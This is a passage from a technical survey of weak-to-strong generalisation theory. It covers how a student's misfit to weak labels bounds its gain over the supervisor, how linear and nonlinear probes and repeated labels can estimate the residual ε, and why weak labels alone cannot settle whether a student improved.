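On all four text datasets, every student had a lower test loss than its supervisor. Larger GPT-2 students had a larger misfit and a lower test loss, and the stronger vision students showed the same pattern, so misfit was useful for ranking students. It was a less reliable measure of the students' gain over their supervisors. The theorem predicts a gain at least as large as the misfit, up to an error from the limited number of heads, but the misfit was consistently larger than the gain.

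Mulgund and Pabbaraju suggest misspecification as a significant reason, noting that students trained on correct labels still had a clearly nonzero test loss. On its own, this is weak evidence for a residual, because some test loss may be unavoidable. If the more likely label for each input has probability 90%, even a model that outputs the exact probabilities has a cross-entropy of 0.325. Limited data and the penalty on the weights can also raise the loss. If the target is the 0-or-1 labels themselves, the penalty makes exact realizability impossible, because a logistic head needs infinite weights to output exactly 0 or 1.

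Another possible cause of the gap between misfit and gain is the number of heads. For the largest student on each dataset, the experiments compared 1, 10, 50 and 100 heads. More heads brought misfit and gain closer together on every dataset except ImageNet, where the 1,000 classes may have needed many more heads. The improvement levelled off, so another cause may also contribute. Adding heads also enlarges the student class and can shrink the residual, so this comparison does not fully separate the two explanations.

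In a more direct test, Mulgund and Pabbaraju measured both test losses against the predictions of the best strong model trained on correct labels, instead of against the true labels. With this change, misfit and gain agreed more closely in the pooled results from the text and vision datasets.

Squared loss makes it easier to see what this result implies. Write f* for the best student's predictions and G* for the gain measured against them. Subtracting the expansion of the supervisor's error for f* from the one for f gives

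M − G = (M − G*) + 2⟨g − s, f − f*⟩.

With a linear student class and an exact fit, M − G* is zero because f* belongs to the class. A large value would suggest that the student had fitted the weak labels badly. The inner product measures how much the best student's errors align with the part of the weak labels that the student failed to reproduce. The same split works for cross-entropy, with a difference in log-odds replacing g − s.

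The closer agreement suggests that much of the discrepancy came from the difference between the truth and the best student, and less from poor optimisation or too few heads. This supports the residual as an explanation, but f − f* is not the same as r, because it also includes the best student's errors from limited data and from the penalty. For an exact linear least-squares student, those extra errors lie inside the class and add nothing to the inner product, but this is not guaranteed for mixtures of logistic heads.

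A gain measured against f*, the best student, means that the student is closer to f* than its supervisor is, but not necessarily closer to the target. Take again the perfect supervisor of the target x₁ + 0.5·x₃. Its student and the best student both learn x₁. Measured against f*, the supervisor has an error of 0.25 and its student has none, so the gain is 0.25 and equals the misfit. Measured against the target, the supervisor has no error and its student has an error of 0.25. With exact linear least squares, the gain equals the misfit for any reference function in the student class, including a function that is zero everywhere, so the equality does not require f* to be a good predictor.

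### Later studies that vary how linear the target is

Li and Cai come closest to testing a residual of known size. Their test has eight equally likely inputs, given by three coordinates u, z and v that are each +1 or −1. The student can use only u and z. One supervisor's labels are 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z and the misfit M is 1. The gain is −1 if the target is 0.5u + v and 3 if it is −0.5u − v. Both targets have ε = 1, so these gains are exactly the two ends of M ± 2√(εM).

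The experiments also covered 161 sizes for the unknown part of the target, with 20,000 random targets at each size. The interval contained the gain for every target, and some gains reached its endpoints. These gains were calculated exactly over all eight inputs, without training a network, so the results confirm the algebra but do not show where real supervisors fall in the interval.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) derives a related result for networks whose features are random and fixed. In one regime, whether the student beats its teacher depends on the sizes of the target's higher-degree components.

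In their 2026 paper on pretraining, Yao and colleagues compared students whose features varied in how well a linear probe could recover the concept from them. The students came from 154 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. The supervisor, a one-billion-parameter model from the same family, labelled which response was more helpful or more harmless in 4,000 examples. Students from the first 15 or so Pythia checkpoints essentially failed to beat their supervisor. Students from later checkpoints did beat it, and their accuracy then levelled off.

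The table shows R², the share of the variation in student accuracy that two measurements explain over the first 50 checkpoints. The measurements are the accuracy of a linear probe on the last layer and the ordinary evaluation loss.

| Model and task | Probe accuracy | Evaluation loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |
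| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |

The supervisor was the same for every checkpoint of a given model and task, so these figures also apply to the gain in accuracy. They are consistent with a smaller residual allowing a larger gain. But some correlation is expected whatever the mechanism, because the probe and the student both improve early in pretraining and use the same features. Probe accuracy is also not the same as ε, and the comparison does not include the misfit.

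*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) finds a similar pattern for factual relations. In 11 models, the more linearly a pretrained model encoded a relation, the better it tended to generalise on that relation after finetuning (correlations of 0.87 to 0.92). This is evidence about the quality of the features more than about the weak-to-strong gain, because the study did not test weak supervision.

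No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have added a nonlinear residual of known size to a trained student's target and compared the gain with M ± 2√(εM).

### An experiment that would test the interval

Such an experiment could start with a pretrained model's features for a large pool of inputs. Treating the pool as the whole population makes averages over it exact. The experimenter picks a nonlinear function, such as the product of two features, and subtracts its best linear fit. The remainder is uncorrelated with every feature, and rescaling it to a mean square of 0.01 gives the residual r. Adding r to any linear readout produces a target with ε = 0.01.

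The weak labels combine the same readout with c·r and an unrelated error u that the student also cannot express. Adjusting u keeps the misfit at the 4ε threshold of 0.04 for every supervisor.

| Strength c of the residual in the weak labels | Size of the unrelated error u | Misfit | Predicted gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| −1 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
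| 1 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

These five cases have the same misfit and the same ε, but their gains span the whole interval. Repeating them with a different ε would change the interval's width. At a misfit of 0.04, the lowest possible gain is 0.02 when ε is 0.0025 and −0.04 when ε is 0.04.

With an exact least-squares fit over the whole pool, the predictions follow from algebra, so a failure would only indicate a bug in the code. Runs that relax one condition at a time would be informative. The experimenter could first train the student on smaller samples, then use gradient descent instead of an exact solution. With 10,000 separate test inputs and roughly Gaussian errors, the standard error of each gain would be about 0.001, small enough to tell neighbouring rows apart. Since r is known, the experimenter could calculate 2cε and attribute the rest of the difference between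 misfit and gain to fitting.

Smaller models trained on correct labels could replace the constructed supervisors. Measuring c for these models would show which part of the interval matters in practice, and whether a misfit above 2ε is enough to guarantee a gain or whether it must exceed 4ε.

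## Can a linear probe measure the residual?

The 4ε rule requires a value for ε, which the weak labels don't provide. Trusted labels, which are known to be correct apart from random noise, can at least give an upper bound. Each has the form y = f(x) + ξ, where ξ has mean zero at every input and mean square σ². We fit a linear probe p on the student's features to some of the trusted labels, then measure its average squared error H on the rest.

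### What the held-out error contains

On a held-out example, the probe's error has three parts:

y − p = ξ + r + (f_V − p).

The noise ξ is uncorrelated with the other two parts because it averages to zero at every input. For a linear student class, the residual r is at right angles to f_V − p, which lies in V. The squares therefore add:

H = σ² + ε + ‖p − f_V‖².

The last term is estimation error, the distance between the fitted probe and the best readout. More labels shrink it but don't change σ² or ε.

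None of the three terms is negative, so H is at least as large as ε. For a convex class that is not a subspace, the product of r with f_V − p can be positive but not negative, which only makes H larger. A probe therefore overstates ε, and for a guarantee this is the safe direction. The lower limit on the gain, M − 2√(εM), falls as ε rises, so putting H in place of ε gives a weaker but valid limit:

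G ≥ M − 2√(HM).

If the misfit is above 4H, the student is therefore guaranteed to have a lower error than its supervisor. For example, if H is 0.054 and the misfit is 0.30, the student's error is lower by at least 0.045.

A probe trained on too few labels, or with a heavy penalty on its weights, still gives a valid upper bound on ε, because every readout in V is at least as far from the target as f_V is. Li and Cai distinguish ε from the error that a regularised learner makes on unlimited correct labels. That error can be much larger than ε, because the penalty pulls the learner away from f_V.

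Because ε depends on the features and the inputs, the certificate holds only if the held-out inputs follow the same distribution as the student's and the probe uses the same layer of the same network, after any finetuning. If the trusted labels contain a systematic mistake, the certificate applies to the mistaken target. H also has sampling error. With 2,000 held-out labels and roughly Gaussian errors, an H of 0.054 has a standard error of about 0.002, so a cautious user would add two standard errors and require a misfit of 0.23 instead of 0.22.

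We can also use held-out trusted labels to measure one student's gain directly, by comparing its squared error with its supervisor's. For a single supervisor, this comparison is usually more informative than the probe, because it measures the actual alignment between the residual and the weak labels instead of assuming the worst alignment. But one value of H from the probe applies to every supervisor whose student uses the same features and inputs.

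### How many labels the probe needs

Estimation error can be far larger than the quantity of interest. Take d uncorrelated Gaussian features and n training labels, and treat the residual as if it were independent noise. An unregularised least-squares probe then has an expected held-out error of

(σ² + ε) · (n − 1)/(n − d − 1).

The sum σ² + ε is the floor, the lowest error any linear readout can have on these labels. The table assumes a floor of 0.05 and 4,096 features, the width of a layer in a language model with about eight billion parameters.

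| Training labels | Error on training labels | Held-out error H | Misfit needed (4H) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 0.009 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 0.085 | 0.34 |
| 20,000 | 0.040 | 0.063 | 0.25 |
| 50,000 | 0.046 | 0.054 | 0.22 |

With 5,000 labels, the probe's estimate is more than five times the true floor. The certificate would then require a misfit of at least 1.11, which is impossible if the weak labels have a mean square of 1, so it could never apply. With 50,000 labels, the estimate is only 9% too high.

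The error on the training labels is too low in every row, because the probe has partly fitted their noise. Using it to estimate ε could certify a gain that doesn't exist.

A ridge penalty helps when there are few labels. If the labels have a variance of 1, the best penalty lowers the expected reading at 5,000 labels from 0.28 to about 0.17. At 50,000 labels it makes almost no difference.

A classical correction divides the sum of squared training errors by n − d instead of n, which gives an unbiased estimate of the floor when the noise is independent of the features. With 5,000 labels, the standard error in this example is about 0.002, so the same labels that produce a held-out error of 0.28 are enough to place the floor close to 0.05. But the estimate can fall above or below the true floor, and it relies on the residual behaving like independent noise, whereas H is an upper limit for any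 kind of residual. Anyone who uses the estimate in the 4ε rule should add a margin for both problems.

### Why accuracy is the wrong reading

Studies of probes usually report accuracy, which can be low even when ε is zero. Suppose the only feature, x, is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the label is 0 or 1. The label is 1 with probability 0.55 when x is +1 and 0.45 when x is −1. The average label for a given x is then 0.5 + 0.05x, which is exactly linear, so ε is zero. But the best possible classifier is right only 55% of the time, and a perfect probe has a held-out squared error of 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, all of it from label noise.

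The opposite also happens. For the label sign(x), a linear rule makes no mistakes at all while ε is 0.36.

Accuracy gives a lower limit on H. With labels of 0 and 1 and a cutoff at 0.5, each misclassified example has a squared error of at least 0.25, so H is at least a quarter of the error rate. The misfit also has an upper limit, as it did for ±1 labels. It is at most 0.25 when the weak labels are between 0 and 1 and the student has a constant term. The certificate therefore needs H below 0.0625, which is impossible for a probe with an accuracy of 75% or less.

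Noise alone can rule out the certificate. If the less likely label occurs more than about 6.7% of the time at every input, σ² exceeds 0.0625 even for an exactly linear target. In the 55% example, the 4H rule requires a misfit of 0.99, about four times the largest possible value, although any positive misfit would be enough with the true ε.

Another common score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same while the squared error changes greatly. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained logistic probes to tell correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions. On textbook-style statements, the average AUROC across four language models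 was 0.775. Across four writing styles, the probes' predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.34 on average. Rescaling the outputs using separate data cut this gap to 0.135, which would lower the squared error without improving the ranking.

### Telling noise from nonlinearity

Whether a large H is a problem depends on how much of it is label noise. *Discrepancies are Virtue*, a theory of weak-to-strong training by Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), defines the student's approximation error (ε here) separately from label noise and assumes that it is much smaller than the noise. If that holds, H could be many times larger than ε even with unlimited labels.

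The best possible linear probe has a held-out error of 0.25 in each of the three cases below. The student's features are x₁ and x₂, and x₃ is a property of the input missing from those features.

| Label | ε | Noise found by repeated labels | Average residual at each predicted value | Advantage of a perfect nonlinear probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ + noise of variance 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
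| x₁ + 0.5·x₁·x₂ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| x₁ + 0.5·x₃ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Repeated labels are the most direct way to estimate the noise variance σ². Two independent labels for the same input differ only through noise, so half their mean squared difference estimates σ². This works even though two labels are too few to estimate any one input's true value well. *Residual variance and the signal-to-noise ratio in high-dimensional linear models* (Dicker, 2012) describes this as a simple version of a well-known problem in statistics. The maximum-likelihood estimate of σ² converges to half the true value in this problem, so using it here would count half the noise as nonlinearity.

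It is possible to remove the noise from H in one step. Multiply the probe's errors on the two labels and average over inputs:

average of (y₁ − p)·(y₂ − p) = ‖f − p‖² = ε + ‖p − f_V‖².

The two noise terms are independent, so they contribute nothing to the average. The remainder is still an upper limit on ε and can replace H in the certificate. In the 55% example, the remainder is zero for a perfect probe. The drawback is sampling error. With a noise variance of 0.2475, reaching a standard error of 0.0025 takes about 9,800 pairs of labels.

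Some targets are easy to measure repeatedly. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how often a language model would solve a given problem. They estimated that rate from 5 attempts per problem for their largest model and 50 for the smaller ones. For a problem with a 50% success rate, the average of 5 attempts has a noise variance of 0.05, and the average of 50 has 0.005, so the same ε would produce noticeably different values of H.

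Independence is harder to ensure with human labels, because two annotators with the same misconception agree, and their shared mistake becomes part of the apparent target. For a question with a fixed answer, repeated correct labels are identical, so σ² is zero and the whole floor is ε.

Lack-of-fit tests look for a pattern in the probe's errors and need no repetition. A common kind, named after Hosmer and Lemeshow, groups examples by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each group with the average label. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that tests based only on the fitted prediction can detect a curved relation between score and outcome, but miss errors in how the inputs combine if those errors are uncorrelated with the score. In the second row of the table, for example, the probe predicts x₁. Among inputs with x₁ = 1, the residual is 0.5·x₂,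 which averages to zero, and the residual also averages to zero among inputs with x₁ = −1. The probe therefore passes the test perfectly even though ε is 0.25.

A more targeted test picks a nonlinear function h of the features, such as x₁·x₂, and subtracts its best linear fit so that h is at right angles to V. The average of (y − p)·h then equals ⟨r, h⟩, with no contribution from noise or from the linear probe's estimation error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

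ε ≥ ⟨r, h⟩² / ‖h‖².

With h = x₁·x₂, the second row gives ⟨r, h⟩ = 0.5 and a lower limit of 0.25, which is the exact value. Choosing h is difficult because 4,096 features have about 8.4 million pairwise products. Testing a few of them and finding nothing is weak evidence about the others.

### What a nonlinear probe can show

A small neural network trained on the same features can search for a suitable h. Let k be such a nonlinear probe. Its held-out error is σ² + ‖k − f‖², so its advantage over the linear probe is

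ε + ‖p − f_V‖² − ‖k − f‖².

The noise has cancelled. If the linear probe has enough labels, its estimation error is negligible and the advantage cannot exceed ε, apart from sampling error. The advantage is then a lower estimate of ε, and H is an upper estimate.

With too few labels, the advantage can be misleading. In the Gaussian example with 5,000 labels, a network that reproduced the best ridge fit would beat the unregularised linear probe by about 0.10, even if the target were exactly linear and the floor were all noise. One remedy is to subtract the best linear fit from k and use the remainder as h in the inequality above. Unlabelled data are enough to find that fit, because k can be evaluated on any input. The trusted labels used to compute ⟨r, h⟩ must be separate from those used to train k.

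An advantage of zero may mean that the target is linear or that the network failed to learn the nonlinear part. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) compared two nonlinear probes that predicted Llama-2's numerical outputs from its hidden activations. The probe that handled the size of the number separately had 33% to 42% lower squared error than a plain network with the same hidden width. Testing only the plain network would have led researchers to underestimate how much information the activations held.

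No nonlinear probe can detect the residual in the third row of the table, because the missing term x₃ is not a function of the features. The term still counts fully towards ε, and a supervisor with access to x₃ may include it in the weak labels. An approximately linear concept can therefore have a residual because it depends nonlinearly on the features or because the features have lost information. A nonlinear probe on the same features measures only the first of these, whereas the repeated-label method covers both.

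### Estimating the floor with fewer labels than features

An ordinary least-squares probe is not useful with 1,000 trusted labels and 4,096 features, because it would match every training label exactly, whatever the target. But the error of the best linear fit is a single number, and we can estimate it without finding the fit.

First rescale the features so that each has mean zero and variance 1 and no two are correlated. For one labelled example, the vector y·x then averages to β, the weights of the best linear fit. A single such vector is extremely noisy. For two different examples, though, the product

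y₁·y₂·(x₁ · x₂)

averages to ‖β‖², the part of the label's mean square that the best fit explains. Here x₁ and x₂ stand for the feature vectors of two examples, and the last dot is an inner product. The noise in the separate coordinates largely cancels when the inner product adds them up, and n labels provide about n²/2 pairs. Subtracting the average over all pairs from the average of y² estimates the floor.

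Kong and Valiant (2018), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, prove that this estimator has an error of order √(d + n)/n. For a fixed accuracy, the number of labels therefore has to grow only with √d, while learning the fit itself takes a number proportional to d. Their theorem lets the label depend on the features in any way, as long as fourth moments stay bounded, so it covers a nonlinear target. Dicker's earlier estimator uses much the same quantities but assumes Gaussian features, Gaussian noise and an exactly linear target. In return it comes with an explicit variance:

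variance ≈ (2/n)·[(d/n)·(σ² + τ²)² + σ⁴ + τ⁴],

where τ² is the part of the label's variance that the linear function explains, and σ² is the rest.

That formula shows how far the method is from certifying a small ε. Suppose the label has variance 1, the floor is 0.05, and there are 4,096 features. With 64 labels, the square root of the number of features, the standard error is about 1.4, which is more than the whole variance of the labels. With 1,000 labels it is 0.10, twice the floor. That is enough to distinguish features that explain 95% of the variance from features that explain half of it, but not an ε of 0.05 from an ε of 0.10. With 5,000 labels it is 0.026, but the classical correction is then far better, with a standard error of about 0.002.

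The rescaling step also needs the correlations between features. Weak-to-strong training normally comes with many unlabelled inputs, and Kong and Valiant show that, for well-behaved features, a number of these proportional to d is enough to estimate the correlations. The estimate adds an error that shrinks as the number of unlabelled inputs grows. If the correlations are unknown, they combine estimates of higher moments, and the number of labels needed gets closer to d as the required accuracy increases. They prove that this increase is unavoidable. With no limit on how the features vary or on the size of the weights, no method that uses many fewer than d labels can reliably tell a perfectly linear target from pure noise. This is because part of the signal can lie in directions in which the features hardly vary, and Kong and Valiant note that real data often have many such directions.

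Estimating the accuracy of the best linear classifier is harder still. Kong and Valiant's results on this problem assume Gaussian features and labels that follow a logistic model. For arbitrary data, they cite a proof that it is computationally intractable even to tell whether some linear classifier reaches 99% accuracy or none exceeds 51%. This difficulty does not affect the estimate of ε, because the squared-loss theorem also applies to 0-or-1 labels once they are centred and scaled.

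Other methods also provide error bars. *EigenPrism* (2015) gives confidence intervals for signal and noise. It assumes that the target is linear, but not that only a few features matter. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference for Multivariate High-Dimensional Linear Models* (2025) considers several target variables together and estimates the share of their total variance that is signal. It cites earlier work in which combining traits improved precision.

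All these methods estimate the sum σ² + ε. Repeated labels can again separate the two terms. The average product of two independent labels for the same input is ‖f‖², and subtracting the estimate of ‖β‖² leaves ε, though with at least as much sampling error as before.

### What control tasks add

A probe with high accuracy may have learned the task itself instead of reading something the model already represents. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in a vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it from the model's features. Since the labels are arbitrary, a probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising words. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

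The table shows their results for tagging parts of speech from the first layer of ELMo, an early pretrained text model.

| Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The network's extra 0.1 points may therefore come from its greater ability to memorise, and not from grammatical information that a linear probe missed.

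However, selectivity does not measure the residual ε, which depends only on how well some readout matches the target across the input distribution. A readout that matches the target by recognising individual words counts as much as any other. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) defines a linear separability gap as the nonlinear probe's selectivity minus the linear probe's. For the table above, that gap is −21.5 points, although a residual cannot be negative and the network was slightly more accurate on the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the control tasks themselves, because the best model for one is a pure memoriser and the task may look little like natural language.

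For weak-to-strong training, the control task results also give some idea of how much of a supervisor's error a student would filter out, which a small ε does not show. A linear readout reproduced random word labels 71.2% of the time, so linear students can express many arbitrary functions of words. If a supervisor consistently mislabels certain words, much of that error may lie within the student's span, and the student will copy that part.

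They also expose a weakness in some held-out tests. If the same words appear in training and test data, a probe that has memorised them can have a low H that would rise on new words. H would still be valid for inputs with the old vocabulary, but the certificate would not carry over to inputs with new words. Mishra and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by keeping the correct and incorrect versions of each medical fact on the same side of the split. Their probes' AUROC still fell by 0.21 on a different medical exam, and putting some of that exam's questions into the original format did not recover the loss.

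### Measured gaps in language models

Several recent studies compare linear and nonlinear probes on the same language model, but they report accuracy or ranking scores instead of squared error. Mishra and colleagues compared a logistic probe with a one-hidden-layer network at the same layer. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) made 18 such comparisons for detecting false answers in English, Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of the two. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared probes that predicted a model's own success.

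| Study and target | Score | Linear | Nonlinear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Mistral, English prompts | AUROC | 0.755 | 0.785 |
| *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Qwen2.5, Hindi answers | AUROC | 0.983 | 0.954 |
| *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Llama-3.1, English answers | AUROC | 0.811 | 0.818 |
| *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Mistral, Hinglish prompts | AUROC | 0.893 | 0.699 |
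| Lugoloobi and colleagues, success by majority vote, high reasoning effort | AUROC | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues, success rate, high reasoning effort | Rank correlation | 0.40 | 0.11 |

AUROC and rank correlation depend only on the order of the predictions, so none of these figures can be converted into a value of ε. If a nonlinear probe does better than a linear one, the concept may have a nonlinear part, but the difference in scores doesn't measure how large that part is.

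The network's small advantage over the linear probe in Mishra and colleagues' study does not show that ε is small for truthfulness. The network improved the AUROC by 0.037 on average, and the two probes' uncertainty ranges overlapped in 15 of 16 conditions. But the probes had only 800 training statements and thousands of features. With so few labels, a network is unlikely to find a nonlinear pattern even if one exists. The linear probes' average accuracy at a cutoff of 0.5 was also only 70%. A linear readout with that accuracy would have an H of at least 0.074, which is already too high for the certificate.

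The Mistral result on Hinglish prompts is a starker example, with the network scoring 0.19 below a linear probe. A network with enough hidden units can approximate any linear function, so this gap comes from its training, not the shape of the concept. The network beat the probe in 10 of the 18 comparisons, by at most 0.03. It scored lower in the other 8, and those differences do not bound ε.

Lugoloobi and colleagues found that, in GPT-OSS-20B, nonlinear probes did much better than linear ones on one target and much worse on a closely related one. They suggest that extended reasoning makes information about success less linearly accessible, at least for majority votes. Each type of probe could use its own best layer and token position, so part of the difference might come from using different features rather than from nonlinearity within one set of features.

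For some concepts, the gap between linear and nonlinear probes is small. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) used ridge regression to predict places and dates from language models' representations, and cites Gurnee and Tegmark's earlier finding that nonlinear probes added little for these targets. This is consistent with a small nonlinear part, but ε could still be large if the features lack information about the target.

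The design best suited to estimating ε comes from *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025). They trained a linear probe to recognise harmful prompts, froze it, and then added terms that multiply features together, one degree at a time, so any improvement must come from the added terms. The training set of roughly 87,000 prompts was large enough to make estimation error a smaller concern. Across four language models with up to 30 billion parameters, the higher-order terms raised accuracy by up to 10% on some categories of harmful prompt. Fitting the same nested probes with squared loss and scoring them on held-out labels would turn that improvement into an estimated lower bound on ε.

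## What can be known when correct labels are scarce or missing?

Measuring ε requires trusted labels, but people use weak-to-strong training for tasks where they have few or none. They may be tempted to fit the probe to weak labels instead, since those are usually plentiful.

### A probe fitted to weak labels

A linear probe fitted to the weak labels by least squares is the student. With unlimited data, its error on fresh weak labels is ‖g − s‖², which is the misfit M. This error measures how far the supervisor's function is from linear, and the target's distance from linear may be much smaller or much larger. In the table, the features are x₁ and x₂.

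| Target | Weak labels | ε | Probe's error on weak labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | x₁ + 0.5·x₃ | 0 | 0.25 |
| x₁ + 0.5·x₃ | x₁ | 0.25 | 0 |
| x₁ + 0.5·x₃ | x₁ + 0.5·x₃ | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the second row, the supervisor and the student both miss x₃, so the probe fits the weak labels perfectly and does not reveal the residual. The probe's error also cannot replace ε in the 4ε rule, because the rule would then require M to be greater than 4M.

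Even the misfit is meaningful only on new inputs. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman give an example in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* where one of the student's features equals the target and many others are pure noise. The noise features let the student reproduce the weak labels almost exactly on its training inputs, so the misfit there is close to zero. On new inputs, those features contribute almost nothing to the student's predictions. In one version of the example, the supervisor's error is 0.40 and the student's is 0.16. Because the target is linear in the student's features, this gain of 0.24 equals the misfit on new inputs.

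### Two targets that fit the same data

Li and Cai prove that more weak labels cannot show whether a student has improved on its supervisor. Their example adds a second supervisor to the earlier test with ±1 coordinates u, z and v, in which the student can use only u and z. The first supervisor's labels are again 2u + z + v, and the second's are −2u + z − v, so their students learn 2u + z and −2u + z, each with a misfit of 1. The target is either 0.5u + v or its negative, and ε is 1 in both cases.

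| Target | Supervisor | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5u + v | 2u + z + v | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |
| 0.5u + v | −2u + z − v | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 |
| −0.5u − v | 2u + z + v | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 |
| −0.5u − v | −2u + z − v | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |

Someone without trusted labels sees the same inputs, weak labels, students and misfits whichever of the two targets is true. Any procedure they run therefore reports a gain for the first supervisor's student with the same probability p under both targets, however many students it trains and even if they know that ε is 1. The procedure is wrong with probability p for one target and 1 − p for the other, so for at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

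For any set of supervisors, adding a function to the target and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves all the weak labels unchanged. Disagreement among supervisors therefore cannot reveal an error they all share.

The supervisors in this example are very poor, since a model that always answered zero would have an error of only 1.25. But good supervisors can leave the same doubt. Suppose the student has features x₁ and x₂ and the weak labels are x₁ + 0.3·x₂ + 0.1·x₃. If the target is x₁ + 0.1·x₃, the supervisor's error is 0.09 and the student's is 0.10. If the target is x₁ − 0.1·x₃, the supervisor's error rises to 0.13 and the student's is still 0.10. In both cases, the student explains about 90% of the target and ε is only 0.01.

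The doubt about the sign comes entirely from the residual. If Li and Cai's target were 0.5u or −0.5u, it would be linear, and each student's gain would equal its misfit of 1. Nobody could tell which student was better, though, because one target would give the first student an error of 3.25 and the second an error of 7.25, and the other target would swap them. Realizability can therefore justify training on a given supervisor's labels without showing which supervisor to use.

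Unlabelled data show that at least one of the two students must improve on its supervisor by 1 or more, but not which one. One student drops v from its labels and the other drops −v. If t is the average of f·v, their gains are 1 − 2t and 1 + 2t, which add up to 2 for every possible target. This is why Li and Cai warn against treating the ranges for different supervisors as independent.

### Assuming a bound on the residual

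An outside bound on ε can show that the gain is positive, since the gain always lies within M ± 2√(εM). In Li and Cai's example the misfit M is 1, so knowing that ε was below 0.25 would be enough to conclude that both students had improved.

Someone without such a bound can use the 4ε rule to find how large ε must be for the guarantee to fail. If the misfit is 0.20, the student is better than its supervisor unless ε is at least 0.05. A subject expert may be able to judge whether a residual of that size is plausible, although the weak labels cannot confirm the judgement.

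A natural approach with several supervisors is to use their average prediction as a first estimate of the target and assume a limit on its error. Li and Cai apply this to their example, where the two supervisors' average is z because the u and v terms cancel. The average omits the target's ±v term, which the student cannot express and which has a mean square of 1. If the limit allows for an error of that size, the first student's gain can again be anywhere between −1 and 3.

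### Knowing the supervisor's training rule

The output of a supervisor that learned from correct labels can carry information about the target. Suppose the supervisor's output g is the exact least-squares fit to the target f on its own known features, and let W be the set of functions those features can express. Then f = g + n, where n is orthogonal to W. The weak labels completely reveal g, the part of the target inside W, but contain no information about n.

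Li and Cai use the word leakage for the part of the student's function that lies outside W. Call it ℓ. Expanding the two errors gives

G = −M + 2⟨n, ℓ⟩.

Only the last term depends on something we cannot observe. If there is no leakage, the gain is known to be exactly −M, because the supervisor already has the best function in W and a student that stays inside W can only do worse. To improve, the student has to go outside W in a direction that matches the missing part of the target, and we cannot tell from this supervisor's labels whether it did.

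Several supervisors with different features can reveal more. Suppose the target is u + v plus some unknown function unrelated to both. One supervisor has only the feature u and another has only v, so their labels are u and v. The student has only the sum u + v. It learns (u + v)/2 from the first supervisor's labels, which lies within the supervisors' combined span. The student's gain over the first supervisor is 0.5 whatever the unknown function is, because that function adds the same amount to both errors.

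Li and Cai's leakage law covers the general case. If the supervisors' training rules are known and each supervisor's output lies in the part of the target space that the rules reveal, then:

- every gain is known exactly when no student leaks outside that space
- every comparison between students is known exactly when all students leak the same function

The second condition is weaker, because a hidden part of the target then shifts all the students' errors equally. That hidden part could still change how each student compares with its supervisor.

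Leakage can leave the sign of the gain undetermined even when the training rules are exact. In another of Li and Cai's examples, two supervisors fit the target on the features u and v, and the student's only feature is u − v + 2z. The target is either u + v + 2z or u + v − 2z. In both cases, the weak labels are u and v, each supervisor's error is 5, and ε is about 3.33. The first supervisor's student has a gain of about 0.17 for the first target and −2.5 for the second. Knowing the training rules, both supervisors' errors and ε is therefore not enough to tell whether training on the weak labels helped.

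The rules are also idealised. A supervisor trained on a finite sample follows them only roughly, and nobody has such an equation for a human expert. A common alternative is to assume that supervisors make unrelated mistakes. Li and Cai show that, with at least three supervisors and a suitable version of that assumption, only one unknown number is still needed to choose the best mixture of labels, though the gains remain unknown.

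### What a few trusted labels can settle

Write q = g − s again for the part of the weak labels that the student fails to reproduce. For any student and supervisor,

G = ‖g‖² − ‖s‖² − 2·(average of f·q).

Unlabelled inputs are enough to calculate the first two terms. The only missing quantity is an average, which the mean of y·q over n trusted labels estimates without bias. In Li and Cai's two worlds, the targets have opposite signs on every input, so one noise-free label is enough to distinguish them, which unlimited unlabelled data could not do.

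With noisy labels, Li and Cai show that the number needed to determine the sign of one gain is of order

(σ²/γ²)·log(1/δ).

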